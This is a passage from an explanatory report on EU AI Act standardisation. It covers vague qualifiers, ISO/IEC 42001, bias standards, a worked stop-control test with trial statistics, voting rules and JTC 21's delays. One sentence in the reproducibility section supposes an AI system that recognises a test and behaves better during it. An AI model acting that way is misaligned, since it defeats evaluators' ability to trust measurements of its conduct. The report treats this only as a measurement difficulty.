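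### Who should choose the values?

The main criticism of IEEE 7000 is that an organisation can choose and rank the values it will then claim to respect. The text is explicit that project teams, stakeholder groups and the organisation's leaders determine the values. In the telemedicine case, the researchers recommended putting knowledge first and building a platform where doctors could support each other's diagnoses. The chief executive, who had the final say, chose equality instead, which meant a service that quickly referred any patient to a good specialist. His choice was defensible, and poorer patients might well have preferred it.

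Spiekermann and Winkler recommend that executives not impose a ranking by "brute force" or without the true consent of stakeholder representatives. But some of the safeguards are weaker than they appear. In their 2022 article, they write that organisations must meet five conditions, including readiness to involve a wide group of stakeholders and commitment to allowing enough time. The standard's introduction, which is expressly not part of the standard, presents these conditions as policies that make it easier to apply.

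Chatham House, a British research institute, argues more broadly against relying on ethics, because ethics is so malleable that civil society finds it difficult to hold companies to their principles, and courts offer no remedy when companies break them. Human rights are already internationally agreed and have legal force. Chatham House notes that IEEE 7000 lists the protection of human rights as its first ethical principle. Spiekermann and Winkler treat human rights agreements as an outer limit on any ranking, but they also observe that "human control" is not an established human right. A lawyer could probably connect the care robot's stop button to a resident's physical safety, but might struggle to do the same for software that ranks benefit claims.

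Defenders of the method reply that no committee could choose the right values for every product. Spiekermann and Winkler give the example of how two voice assistants responded in 2017 to a user who said "I am so sad." Amazon's Alexa replied that it wished it had arms to cuddle the user, while Yandex's Russian assistant answered that nobody had said life was fun. The first reply expresses compassion and the second toughness, and neither value appears on the usual lists of AI principles. A committee that tried to settle such questions for every product would either never finish or write something so abstract that companies would still have to choose the values themselves.

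Spiekermann and Winkler add that lists of principles can distract designers from what people actually want. Students who had read one named privacy as the main ethical issue in a fashion shop's location-tracking system. Another group, which had not read the list but had visited the shop, found that its elderly customers cared more about getting help quickly. The comparison is suggestive, but the visit itself may explain the difference.

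Schiff warns that process standards can encourage box-ticking, but that companies may game standards that set fixed outcomes, and auditors may find them hard to check. IEEE 7000 is also, by its own account, less useful for a generic product, such as a computer chip, whose eventual use is unknown. Spiekermann and Winkler suggest starting the analysis when a company trains or adapts a general system for a particular industry.

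The defenders are right about values that emerge only from talking to the people affected, but their argument is much weaker for hazards that engineers already know about. A committee on care robots can know without collecting 467 stakeholder comments that someone may have to stop the robot mid-lift. It can make the stop control compulsory in its own standard, so that no manufacturer can rank it below efficiency, and leave manufacturers to use IEEE 7000 for questions the committee cannot foresee. A campaigner could also use the method herself, by working out the requirement with nurses and residents and then giving the committee the finished text and a record of why each part is there.

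## Wording a requirement so that a product can fail it

If a campaigner gives a committee a finished clause requiring a stop control, someone will probably ask to add "where appropriate". The request may be sensible. Suddenly halting aircraft software can be dangerous, and the phrase lets an engineer who works on it support the clause without listing every exception. But it also lets the maker of a care robot decide that a stop control is not appropriate for its product.

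Words such as "appropriate", "acceptable" and "where feasible" get into standards because people who disagree can all vote for them. A clause that contains them can cover warehouses, hospitals and banks without anyone in the meeting having to say how many failed stops are too many. The provider usually decides that later. Judges eventually interpret such words in laws and publish their reasons, but a provider can interpret them in private.

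### How the AI Act's open words reach the provider

Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risk throughout a system's life. According to the European Commission's *Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards* (2024), they must first eliminate or reduce each risk through design, "in as far as technically feasible". If a risk remains, they must add protective measures "where appropriate". They must also give deployers information and, where appropriate, training.

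For the care robot, the design measure might be a mechanical brake that works even if the software crashes, the protective measure an alarm that summons a nurse, and the information a page in the manual. Each qualifier gives the manufacturer a chance to settle for the next, cheaper measure. The word "technically" is worth keeping because it makes it harder for the manufacturer to use cost as an excuse. A drafter who shortens the phrase to "where feasible" removes that protection, perhaps without noticing.

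Article 9 also lets a provider sell a system with some remaining risk if that risk "is judged to be acceptable", but it does not specify who decides. The draft standard on risk management from JTC 21, CEN/CENELEC's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management*, requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but specifies no acceptable levels, according to its abstract. Providers therefore have to set the levels themselves. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a US think tank, describes a similar arrangement for other words in the Act, in which a provider's own risk management, along with guidance from standards, helps determine what counts as "effective" human oversight or "appropriate" data.

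The Act does close one loophole by requiring providers to test their systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". A provider therefore has to write down its pass mark before it sees the results. It could choose a lenient one, but the authorities would at least have a figure to dispute.

Article 15 is looser. It requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lost in Vagueness* that these provisions contain no parameters, metrics or thresholds. According to the Act itself, suitable benchmarks and measurement methods are still lacking.

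### What a robustness clause would have to specify

Robustness roughly means that a system keeps performing well when conditions change. An ISO/IEC technical report on neural networks defines it more strictly, in Tamponi and colleagues' paraphrase, as maintaining performance "under any circumstances". No real system can do that, and a definition is of little use to a buyer if every product fails it or every product meets it.

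Tamponi and colleagues propose splitting robustness into "robustness of what" and "robustness to what". A committee has to name the performance that must stay stable and the changes, or "perturbations", that the system must withstand. It can then choose a test that produces those changes, a metric for how much performance suffers, and a threshold for how much loss is tolerable. The provider decides anything the committee leaves unspecified.

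They show how much the choices can vary by comparing two published studies of systems that detect disease in medical images:

| What a clause would have to specify | Kidney cancer in tissue images | Signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Deliberate manipulation of the image | Patients from a different population |
| Test | Six kinds of attack, each at three strengths | Train the system on images from a hospital in Shenzhen, then test it on US images |
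| Metric | How well the system separates positive from negative cases before and after the attack; share of attacks that succeed | How well the system separates positive from negative cases in each population |

Both systems use convolutional neural networks, but a hospital could learn little about one from a test of the other. An X-ray system might do well on patients in Shenzhen and badly on patients in the United States, and testing it against deliberate manipulation would not reveal the difference.

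The comparison includes no pass mark. Tamponi and colleagues, though critical of vague standards, do not expect one threshold to suit everyone. They think tolerable losses depend on where people use the system, and should be smaller where more is at stake, as in clinical decisions.

Choosing a metric also involves a value judgment. For a children's video filter, Tamponi and colleagues would rather block some harmless videos than let a harmful one through. A shop that uses AI to spot thieves may accept false alarms to catch as many thieves as possible. Customers whom a guard wrongly stops might choose differently, but a standard that lets the provider choose the metric does not require anyone to ask them.

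### ISO/IEC 42001, clause by clause

In ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42's management system standard, the organisation makes nearly all of these choices itself. The text, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), contains plenty of "shalls". These are the parts that matter most for a stop control:

| Clause | What the organisation must do | What this could mean for the care robot |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | Identify interested parties and their requirements, and decide which requirements the management system will address | The manufacturer notes that residents want a stop control, and decides whether to deal with it here |
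| 4.3 | Set the boundaries of the management system | The system may cover only part of the company |
| 5.2 | Adopt an AI policy "appropriate to the purpose of the organization", with a commitment to meet applicable requirements | Any legal duty to provide a stop control counts as an applicable requirement |
| 6.1.1 | Set criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks | The manufacturer chooses the tolerable failure rate |
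| 6.1.2 and 6.1.4 | Assess risks, and the system's impact on individuals and society | The manufacturer has to consider a resident who cannot stop a lift |
| 6.1.3 and Annex A | Treat the risks, and justify including or leaving out each control in a "statement of applicability" | The manufacturer records why it did or did not adopt a safeguard |

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, treats clauses 6.1.2 to 6.1.4 as the critical risk requirements. Under them, an auditor could refuse a certificate to a manufacturer that had no risk criteria or could not explain why it had left out a control. The manufacturer's records could also help after an accident by showing that it had known about the hazard.

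None of this sets a test that the robot itself can fail. A manufacturer whose criteria tolerate one failed stop in five can assess that risk, accept it, document the decision and still conform, unless a law or contract forbids it. Some auditors may press for a better justification than others, but the standard contains no figure they can hold the company to.

The European Commission rejected this standard for the quality management system that Article 17 of the AI Act requires, because it found "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and in the overall objective.

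The fight in JTC 21 over the word "risk" was between two definitions. ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", and that effect may be positive or negative, so a company's own gains could enter the calculation. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, in line with other EU product safety laws.

ISO/IEC 42001 is meant to help an organisation handle AI responsibly "in pursuing its objectives", whereas an Article 17 system has to ensure that the provider complies with the Act, through procedures for matters such as design control, testing and reporting serious incidents. A company could meet its own objectives and still sell a robot that breaks the law. The Commission's 2024 analysis also criticised ISO/IEC 42001 and its companion guidance on risk management for focusing on organisations more than products, offering much guidance but few requirements,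 and leaving gaps in technical coverage.

*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, from the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), suggested that new European standards for the Act could still refer to some of this standard's clauses. For Article 17, however, JTC 21 drafted a separate standard, EN 18286.

On 13 March 2026 CEN approved ISO/IEC 42001 as a European Standard without modification, so its name now begins with "EN". The prefix brings no presumption of conformity with the AI Act, but a hospital's purchasing department could easily assume that a standard called EN ISO/IEC 42001 supports the Act.

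### Treating bias without defining it

ISO/IEC TS 12791 provides techniques for mitigating "unwanted bias" in systems that sort cases into categories or predict a number. Organisations of any type or size can apply them at any stage of a system's life (ISO/IEC, 2024). The European edition, CEN/CENELEC's *Information technology* (2024), came out about two weeks later. The published scope mentions no limit on how much bias may remain once a provider has applied the techniques.

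Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, argue that the document avoids the question of what bias is. They find this understandable because an international committee would struggle to agree on an answer.

Suppose, for example, that a system selects people for a benefit from two groups of 100 applicants. Fifty people in the first group are entitled to it, and 20 in the second. A system that makes no mistakes selects 50 from the first group and 20 from the second. A system that must select equal numbers might take 35 from each, but it would then turn away at least 15 entitled people in the first group and accept at least 15 in the second who do not qualify. Some people will call the first result biased, and others the second. The argument gets harder if officials have for years wrongly recorded people in the second group as ineligible.

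A mitigation technique can push the system towards either result. A provider could apply one diligently and document every step without anyone having decided which result the applicants are entitled to.

Davis and Schmidt think JTC 21 has an advantage over SC 42 here, because it can start from EU fundamental rights law and does not need worldwide agreement. But they warn that bias depends heavily on context, so JTC 21 may produce a standard too vague to guide providers or too prescriptive for the variety of systems it has to cover. In an updated draft of its request in January 2025, the Commission told CEN and CENELEC to "gather relevant expertise" in fundamental rights. Experts can explain how each measure of fairness would affect applicants, but the committee would still have to choose one.

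### The Commission's checklist

When JTC 21 delivers a harmonised standard, the Commission will assess it against a checklist that it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. The checklist was originally a guide for outside consultants, but for AI the Commission is using its own staff. These criteria bear most directly on wording:

- The text must be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices.
- Tests must be reproducible and show objectively whether a product meets the legal requirements.
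- Requirements must concern the design and properties of the product, not the competence or resources of the company.
- The standard should avoid interpreting legal requirements or repeating them unsuitably.

A requirement for a stop control "where appropriate" fails the first of these. CEN-CENELEC guidance also requires a standard to contain "objectively verifiable requirements and test methods" to receive a positive assessment. A campaigner can quote both in a committee meeting, where they should carry more weight than an appeal to human autonomy.

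The checklist is hard to apply. If a committee replaces "appropriate level" in Article 15 with "below 1%", someone may accuse it of interpreting the law instead of repeating it. It is safer to present the number as one way of meeting the legal duty, since providers can still prove compliance by other means. The rule about products also suits a stop button better than a quality management system, which necessarily governs a company.

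In February 2025 about a dozen officials used the checklist to review all the draft harmonised standards for the AI Act. The Commission says the main problems concerned how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. It has not said which drafts had these problems, or whether they contained too much detail or too little. Too little seems more likely, because the JRC had already warned against requirements that were "overly abstract or open".

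Cross-references between the standards can also weaken a stop clause. The human oversight standard might refer to the risk management standard for the tolerable failure rate, and the risk management standard might leave the rate to the provider. A reviewer who read only one of them could assume that the other specified the rate.

### A stop clause with numbers

"The operator can stop the system" sounds clear, but a manufacturer could claim to meet it with a robot that stops after a minute, or on the third press of the button. For the care robot, a committee could write this instead:

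> When a person presses the stop control during a lift, the arms shall stop within one second and hold the resident's weight until a person restarts the lift. The robot shall do this in more than 99% of presses. The assessor shall run 299 independent trials on production robots, using the software version intended for sale, under conditions drawn at random from the annex. The robot passes if it fails none of them.

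The figure of 299 is the smallest number of trials that a robot failing exactly 1% of the time has less than a 5% chance of getting through. Such a robot has a 0.99 chance of getting through one trial and a 0.99ⁿ chance of getting through n, which first drops below 5% at 299. Engineers call this 95% confidence, meaning that a robot that fails 1% of the time or more would pass the test less than one time in twenty. It does not mean that a robot that has passed is 95% certain to be good enough.

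Manufacturers may object that a single unlucky trial would sink a good product. The committee can allow one failure if it also increases the number of trials. The chance of at most one failure is 0.99ⁿ + n × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹, which first drops below 5% at 473 trials. The two tests are about equally strict with a robot at the limit, but the longer one is kinder to better robots:

| Robot's true failure rate | Chance of passing 299 trials with no failures | Chance of passing 473 trials with at most one failure |
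|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 32% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 92% |

A campaigner could reasonably agree to allow one failure if the manufacturer accepts 174 more trials. The table also shows that manufacturers have to aim for a failure rate well below the limit, because a robot that fails half as often as the clause allows would probably fail either test.

The clause also needs a rule about retesting. A manufacturer whose robot fails 1% of the time could repeat the 299 trials until the robot passed them all, and would have a better than even chance of succeeding within 14 attempts. The assessor should have to report every trial, and a manufacturer that fails should have to change the robot before trying again.

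The same calculation works for any limit, so it gives no reason to choose 1%. A limit of 10% needs 29 trials without a failure, and a limit of 0.1% needs 2,995. If residents and nurses press the stop control 10,000 times a year, robots just inside the 1% limit will fail almost 100 times. Whether that is tolerable depends on what happens to the residents in those lifts, whether a nurse is close enough to help, and what a more reliable control would cost. Residents, nurses and manufacturers can argue about these questions, which a statistician cannot settle. A committee that picks 1% because 299 trials fit into a working week has based the limit on the testing budget instead. The one-second limit and the 95% confidence level require the same kind of judgement.

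### What the trials can miss

The trials are also weak evidence about conditions that the laboratory leaves out. Suppose the stop command travels over the nursing home's wireless network, and the laboratory's network never drops. The robot could pass all 299 trials. If the nursing home's network is down 3% of the time, and the stop control never works without a network, the robot will fail to stop on at least 3% of presses, three times the limit. More trials in the same laboratory would not detect this problem, and passing them would make people more confident in a failure rate that is too low.

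Adding network failures to the annex helps, but if the assessor samples conditions in proportion to how often they occur in real life, only about nine of the 299 trials will include a network failure. If a committee wants the limit to hold in normal use, at full load and during a network failure, it has to require 299 trials in each condition, or 897 in all.

The trials must also be independent. If the assessor presses the button 299 times in one afternoon, on one robot with a fresh battery, the trials will share whatever was unusual about that robot and that afternoon. A software update can make the result obsolete, so the clause should specify which changes require a new test.

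The same AI model can respond differently to the same input, so Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, do not expect two laboratories to get identical outputs. They count a test as reproducible if the properties it measures stay stable under controlled variation. Laboratories would report how much the results varied between runs and hardware configurations, and give confidence intervals for safety measurements. For the care robot, two laboratories could record different stopping times for individual lifts and still agree that the robot met the limit. Reproducible results would not be enough for a system that could recognise a test and behave better during it, which is one reason alignment is harder to measure than a stopping time.

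### The case for looser wording

Bisconti and Galisai still argue that general AI standards should not contain thresholds. AI is usually one component of a larger system that includes people, machines and working routines, and the danger depends on all of them. They note that a miss rate acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in a tool that supports medical diagnosis.

They want general standards to define families of tests and the evidence providers must keep, with "hooks" where sector-specific standards, or profiles, can add their own limits. A profile for clinical software could set the minimum share of sick patients that a system must detect, while one for rail transport could use the same tests with different limits. For the stop requirement, the general standard would demand a stop control, a safe state and a test method, and a profile for care robots would add the one-second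 and 1% limits.

The JRC takes a similar view on human oversight. It doubts that a standard can prescribe measures for every AI system, but it wants clear requirements on how providers select, implement and test them, leading to "verifiable outcomes". Tamponi and colleagues call the JRC's wish for standards that are both generic and context-sensitive "a hardly feasible ambition", yet they too propose general standards supplemented by more specific ones.

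Tamponi and colleagues differ from the JRC mostly on how much the general layer can achieve alone. The JRC would add sector-specific requirements only when necessary. Tamponi and colleagues found little sign of such requirements in the current work on robustness, and doubted that the planned standards would satisfy the Commission's request. Under that request, a standard that cannot cover every intended purpose should at least offer a range of technical options, with guidance on how to apply them. This is better than the word "appropriate" alone, but a provider can still choose the easiest option. Where the general standard leaves details to a sector-specific profile, it gives no protection on those points until a committee writes the profile.

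The speed of AI development is another reason for caution about fixed numbers. Tamponi and colleagues warn that benchmarks can become obsolete within months, while an ISO/IEC standard may stand for years. If most care robots soon fail fewer than one stop in 100,000, the worst manufacturer on the market could still pass a limit of 1%. The AI Act requires providers to take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art", so a looser clause could become stricter as engineering improves, without anyone revising it. But this works only if an authority notices the improvement and insists on it.

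Tamponi and colleagues suggest that the European standards bodies maintain a repository of recommended tests, to which providers could propose additions. The repository would be quicker to update than a standard. But providers would have a reason to propose tests that their own products pass, so someone independent would need to decide which tests to recommend.

A precise test may also lead manufacturers to design only for the test. If the annex lists 40 situations, a manufacturer can tune its robot to stop in those 40 and neglect the rest. A committee could instead publish the kinds of condition and the limit, and have the assessor draw the exact combinations at the time of testing, much as schools publish a syllabus but not the exam questions. Two laboratories would then run different trials, but their results should agree within the expected statistical margin. The committee can also keep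 a process requirement for manufacturers to look for other hazards, since they may otherwise stop looking once a product passes the stop test.

Bisconti and Galisai suggest that when nobody knows enough to set a limit, a standard could require the provider to release the system in stages, with safeguards and monitoring for early signs of trouble. This is more honest than inventing a number, and a provider that skipped a stage would clearly fail the requirement.

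Where a committee knows enough to set a limit, it can put a default in the general standard: the system shall reach a safe state within one second in more than 99% of attempts, unless a standard for its sector sets another limit. Aircraft engineers could still get an exception, but their sector's committee would have to write it down and give a figure. Care-robot manufacturers would have to meet the default until their own sector agreed on a better limit.

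## Getting the draft through comments and votes

A committee can accept a one-second limit for a stop control in spring and lose it by autumn. The clause has to get through several rounds of comments before anyone votes on the finished text, and in most of them someone can propose a softer version. Standards that JTC 21 writes itself take roughly this route:

| Step | What happens | What can happen to a "shall" |
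|---|---|---|
| Working draft | Experts in a working group write the text and comment on each version | The group can soften it at any meeting |
| Commission check | Officials assess whether the text could support the AI Act | Drafters may rewrite it to meet their objections |
| Public enquiry | National bodies vote and comment for 12 weeks | Anyone may propose a change, but the text stays as it is |
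| Comment resolution | The working group accepts, adapts or rejects each comment | The group can soften it for the last time |
| Formal vote | National bodies approve or reject the whole text | Nothing, because technical changes are no longer possible |

The Commission added its check before the enquiry in November 2025, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The check can lead to major revisions. After officials reviewed the working draft on cybersecurity and listed improvements it needed before it could give a presumption of conformity, the drafting team began a comprehensive rewrite.

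Working groups also resolve comments before the enquiry, and an expert who loses can ask the group to reconsider. By December 2025 the group on risk management was finishing its review of more than 400 such requests, on top of the 1,300 comments it had received. At five minutes each, 1,300 comments take 108 hours, or 27 weeks for a group that meets for four hours a week. JTC 21 therefore set strict time limits on comment resolution in its new calendar. The limits make it harder for a company to wear everyone else down with objections, but under them a group may also deal with a stop clause in five minutes on a poorly attended call.

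The enquiry is the public's only direct opportunity to comment, and its dates vary by country. The Serbian standards institute's record of the risk management draft, *AI Risk Management* (ISS, 2026), shows a 12-week European ballot opening on 7 May 2026. In Finland, SFS (2026) took comments from 10 May to 9 July. Germany's consultation on a bilingual edition, *AI Risk Management* (DIN, 2026), opened on 11 September, six weeks after the ballot should have closed. Anyone who waited for the German consultation could still suggest changes, but presumably too late to influence Germany's vote.

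### Spotting a weaker clause

Suppose an early draft for the care robot reads "The arms shall stop within one second". Each of these changes would weaken it:

| What changes | Later draft |
|---|---|
| Verb | "The arms should stop within one second" |
| Position | An informative annex mentions a one-second stop as an example of good practice |
| Qualifier | "The arms shall stop within one second where practicable" |
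| Definition | The sentence is the same, but "stop" now means "begin to slow down" |
| Reference | "The arms shall stop within the time given in the provider's risk management plan" |

Counting the "shalls" in each draft would reveal the first two changes but miss the others, so a reader also has to compare qualifiers, definitions and cross-references. It also helps to check Annex ZA, which every candidate for a harmonised standard needs and which matches its clauses to the articles of the law. If one draft matches the stop clause to Article 14 and the next doesn't, the drafters may have decided that the clause no longer does what the law requires.

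Outsiders can rarely make this comparison, because JTC 21's drafts are confidential until the enquiry. They can compare the enquiry draft with the published standard, if they can afford both, but they can't get earlier versions or the records that would show who asked for a change. When Corporate Europe Observatory requested the agendas and minutes of one working group, the European Commission replied that its digital department did not receive them directly. These rules make it very hard to document a change from "shall" to "should". On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman asked the Commission for more openness (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

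In the public sample of CEN and CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026), a note records one change of verb from the AI Act. The definition of an AI system uses "can" instead of "may". This change is harmless because "may" in a standard signals permission, and the definition only describes what AI systems are able to do.

Two other features of the draft matter more. Its process covers risks to fundamental rights, but the detailed material on deciding which interferences with those rights are acceptable is in an informative annex, so a provider can ignore it and still conform. The draft names only one other standard whose content can form part of its requirements, Part 1 of JTC 21's trustworthiness framework. In May 2026 the draft gave the subject of Part 1 as logging, transparency and human oversight. By July JTC 21 had split these subjects into three parts, and a Luxembourg government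 data sheet, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), lists Part 1 as logging alone and human oversight as Part 3. Unless the editors update the reference, a clause meant to send providers to the rules on human oversight will send them to the rules on logging, and a stop requirement could be lost without anyone arguing against it.

ETUC also reports that the experts set aside some contributions to finish the risk management standard sooner, and planned to use them from 2026 in a separate "Risk Catalogue". The Luxembourg data sheet includes a checklist of AI risks that JTC 21 is preparing as a Technical Report, which is probably the same project. A Technical Report can't require providers to do anything that those contributions would have required.

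### How many votes a draft needs

At ISO, an enquiry draft or final draft can pass only if at least two-thirds of the votes from the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all the votes from national bodies are against. Abstentions don't count.

Suppose 36 participating members vote and nobody else does. A result of 27 to 9 passes because no more than a quarter of the votes are against. A result of 26 to 10 fails because 28% of the votes are against, even though the 72% in favor is well above two-thirds.

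When only participating members vote, the limit on negative votes is the harder test because it requires 75% in favour. The two-thirds test can change the result only when other national bodies also vote. If 30 participating members split 19 to 11 in favour and 20 other national bodies all vote in favour, only 22% of the 50 votes are negative, but the draft fails because only 63% of the participating members voted for it. Other national bodies can also block a draft that has enough support from participating members. If participating members vote 24 to 6 in favour and four other national bodies vote against, ten of the 34 votes are negative, which is 29% and over the 25% limit.

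These rules give a single country a lot of bargaining power when the vote is close to the threshold. At 26 to 10, the supporters need one opponent to change sides or two to abstain. If an opponent offers its vote during comment resolution in return for adding "where practicable" to the stop clause, the rest of the committee may think this a small concession to save three years' work. A campaigner who wants to stop a weak text can also use the threshold, because she needs only ten of the 36 countries to vote against it.

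CEN and CENELEC use a double majority, much like the one EU governments use in the Council. Their internal regulations require at least 55% of the national members that vote to be in favour, and those members' countries to contain at least 65% of the population of all the countries voting. Abstentions again don't count.

If all 34 members vote, 19 have to be in favour, since 18 would be only 53%. The 34 countries have about 630 million people, so opponents representing more than about 220 million can block a standard. Germany, France and Italy together have around 211 million, but with the Netherlands they reach 229 million and could defeat a text that the other 30 members supported. The 16 smallest members could also block it, with only about 8% of the population, because they would leave just 18 in favour. Someone with time to lobby only a few national bodies should therefore probably start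 with the large ones.

### JTC 21 misses its deadlines

The Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act appeared in the Official Journal, and wanted them by April 2025. JTC 21 missed that deadline, and the Commission issued a new request in June 2025. Sources disagree on the new deadline, but JTC 21 missed both reported dates. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation by JTC 21's secretariat, gives August 2026. A briefing from the European Parliament's research service gives August 2025, which would have left the committee two months to complete standards it had not finished in two years.

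The secretariat blamed the delay on the technical difficulty of standards that were "the first of their kind", the time needed to reach consensus, and the large number of experts who had never drafted a standard. In September 2025 it expected to deliver the first standards in the third or fourth quarter of 2026. The AI Act's main high-risk duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026, so providers could have had to comply before they had any standard to follow.

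On 30 September the technical boards that supervise the committees of CEN and CENELEC froze new AI projects unconnected with the Commission's request, as ETUC reported. The freeze was to last until JTC 21 had completed the enquiries on the requested standards and dealt with the comments. In mid-October the boards adopted a package of exceptional measures, with a target of the fourth quarter of 2026. The package handed the six badly delayed drafts to a small group of active experts and let JTC 21 publish a standard straight after a successful enquiry, without a formal vote.

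The leaders of several AI standards projects wrote to CEN and CENELEC asking them to restore the normal consensus process, according to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025). They argued that giving the drafts to handpicked experts broke the organisations' internal rules and the core principles of standardisation. The law firm CMS notes in *Speed vs Safety* (2025) that these drafts covered trustworthiness, datasets and bias. In these areas, a choice of wording is often also a choice between values, so who takes part matters more than usual.

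CEN and CENELEC defended the package as exceptional and temporary. They said that they had consulted the four Annex III organisations, that the working groups could still comment on each draft, and that the enquiry would remain open to everyone.

That is a reasonable defence of the small drafting group, but a less convincing one of skipping the formal vote. If JTC 21 skips that vote, it will address the comments from the enquiry only in the next version of the standard, although it has promised to start on that version immediately after publication. A country that finds the stop clause too weak would have to accept it for now or vote against the entire standard. Skipping the vote could also protect a strong clause, because nobody could soften it after the enquiry. Anyone who wants to influence the first edition would therefore have to do so before the enquiry begins.

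JTC 21 did not use the shortcut for EN 18286 on quality management, the first standard to finish. Its working group agreed the draft unanimously on 14 October 2025. The enquiry ran from 30 October to 22 January, and 17 partner and liaison organisations could comment alongside the national bodies, according to Adam Leon Smith in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. CEN and CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* reports that the working group then reviewed all the comments and the draft went to a formal vote.

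### Where the standards stand

The European Parliament research service's briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated on 21 October 2026, lists one harmonised standard as published and the rest as still in development. The table gives the last public milestone before December 2026 for each area of the Commission's request.

| Area | Main document | Last public milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published in 2026 and cited in October |
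| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Enquiry from May to July 2026; German consultation closed on 11 November |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | German consultation closed on 7 October 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1, with ISO/IEC 24970 | In development; the ISO/IEC enquiry was due to close in February 2026 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | In development |
| Accuracy | Planned in 2025 as part of the trustworthiness framework | In development; JTC 21 had planned an enquiry for February 2026 |
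| Robustness | Planned in the same draft as accuracy | In development, with the same planned enquiry date |
| Data quality and governance | prEN 18284 on datasets, prEN 18283 on bias | In development; working draft on bias circulated in March 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | In development; rewrite under way in December 2025 after the Commission's review |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development; JTC 21 had planned an enquiry by February 2026 |

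JTC 21 has repeatedly been too optimistic about its schedule. In December 2025 it expected to send human oversight to enquiry on 23 January 2026, in a single document with logging and transparency, but Germany was still taking comments on human oversight in October 2026. CEN and CENELEC titled their news item on the committee's plenary that month "Final stretch before the publication", but publication by the end of the year now looks very unlikely for most of the ten areas.

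The first standard to be finished deals with how a provider organises itself, perhaps because companies can agree to keep procedures and records without agreeing how often a stop control may fail or which unequal results count as bias. But quality management also had an easier start, because experts could draw on ISO/IEC 42001 and decades of similar standards in other industries.

### The law waits for the standards

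The delay led the Commission to propose, on 19 November 2025, that the high-risk duties should apply only once standards and other support tools were available. This would have given opponents of the duties a reason to prolong the committee's work, since each month spent arguing about a stop clause could have postponed the legal duty to provide a stop control.

The amendment the EU adopted sets fixed dates instead. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval on 29 June 2026. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for the sensitive uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and access to welfare benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. These dates are 16 months and a year later, respectively, than originally planned. The amendment gives the late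 standards as one reason for the delay.

The amendment did more than postpone the rules for machinery. It took machines and their AI safety components out of the high-risk rules that apply directly, and the Commission has until August 2028 to add equivalent safeguards to the EU's Machinery Regulation. Ståhl and Romani (2026) object on behalf of workers in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*. They accept that manufacturers can use the AI Act's standards in the meantime, but point out that standards can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee. Their example is a forklift driver whose AI-controlled emergency brake fails to recognise a colleague. If the care robot counts as machinery, its manufacturer could follow JTC 21's standard on human oversight during this period, but the AI Act's own stop duty would not apply directly to the robot.

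### Speed, consensus and strength

A committee can finish quickly by leaving out whatever people disagree about, or by giving fewer people a say. JTC 21 has done some of both, setting aside contributions on risks and handing drafts to a small group. The small group could write firmer clauses than a full working group because it has fewer people to satisfy. Without the earlier drafts, outsiders can't judge whether it has done so.

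Taking longer hasn't reliably produced strong standards either. The risk management draft reached the enquiry stage three years after the Commission's first request, following well over a thousand comments. It still lets each provider decide how much risk is acceptable, which was probably easier to agree on than a numerical limit.

In October 2026 the European Commission proposed cutting the average time for setting standards from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). It would set clearer deadlines and clarify when it may use common specifications, which are technical rules it can issue itself if standards aren't ready. The possibility of common specifications could help a campaigner, because a company that drags out the argument over a stop clause risks having the Commission write one instead.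 Without that fallback, a deadline mostly helps those who would mind least if the standard never appeared.

The fixed dates also give a campaigner more reason to hold out for a better stop clause, at least until lawmakers start to discuss another postponement. Under the Commission's original proposal, blocking a weak clause could have delayed the legal duty along with the standard. Now, for the systems still directly under the Act, the duty applies from the fixed date whether or not the standard is ready. A provider without a standard has to show for itself that a person can stop its system, whereas a provider that follows a weak, cited standard gets a presumption of conformity.

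## Giving the standard legal effect, and challenging it

Even after its final vote, a standard brings a presumption of conformity under EU law only once the European Commission has cited it in the Official Journal. By late October 2026, the Commission had cited only one of the standards for the AI Act, EN 18286 on quality management.

### From request to presumption

The EU has relied on harmonised standards since 1985, and each one goes through the same steps.

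| Step | What happens | Dates for EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The Commission asks the standards bodies for a standard and sets the terms | May 2023, replaced in June 2025 |
| Delivery | CEN and CENELEC adopt the finished text and offer it for citation | Adopted on 12 July 2026 |
| Assessment | Commission officials compare the text with the law and the request | Complete by October 2026 |
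| Citation | The Commission adopts a decision and publishes the reference in the Official Journal | 14 October 2026 |
| Presumption | Providers that follow the standard can rely on it as proof of compliance | From the citation |

The legal act is Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The Spanish trade site Ingenieros.es reported that the Commission announced the citation five days later, on 19 October.

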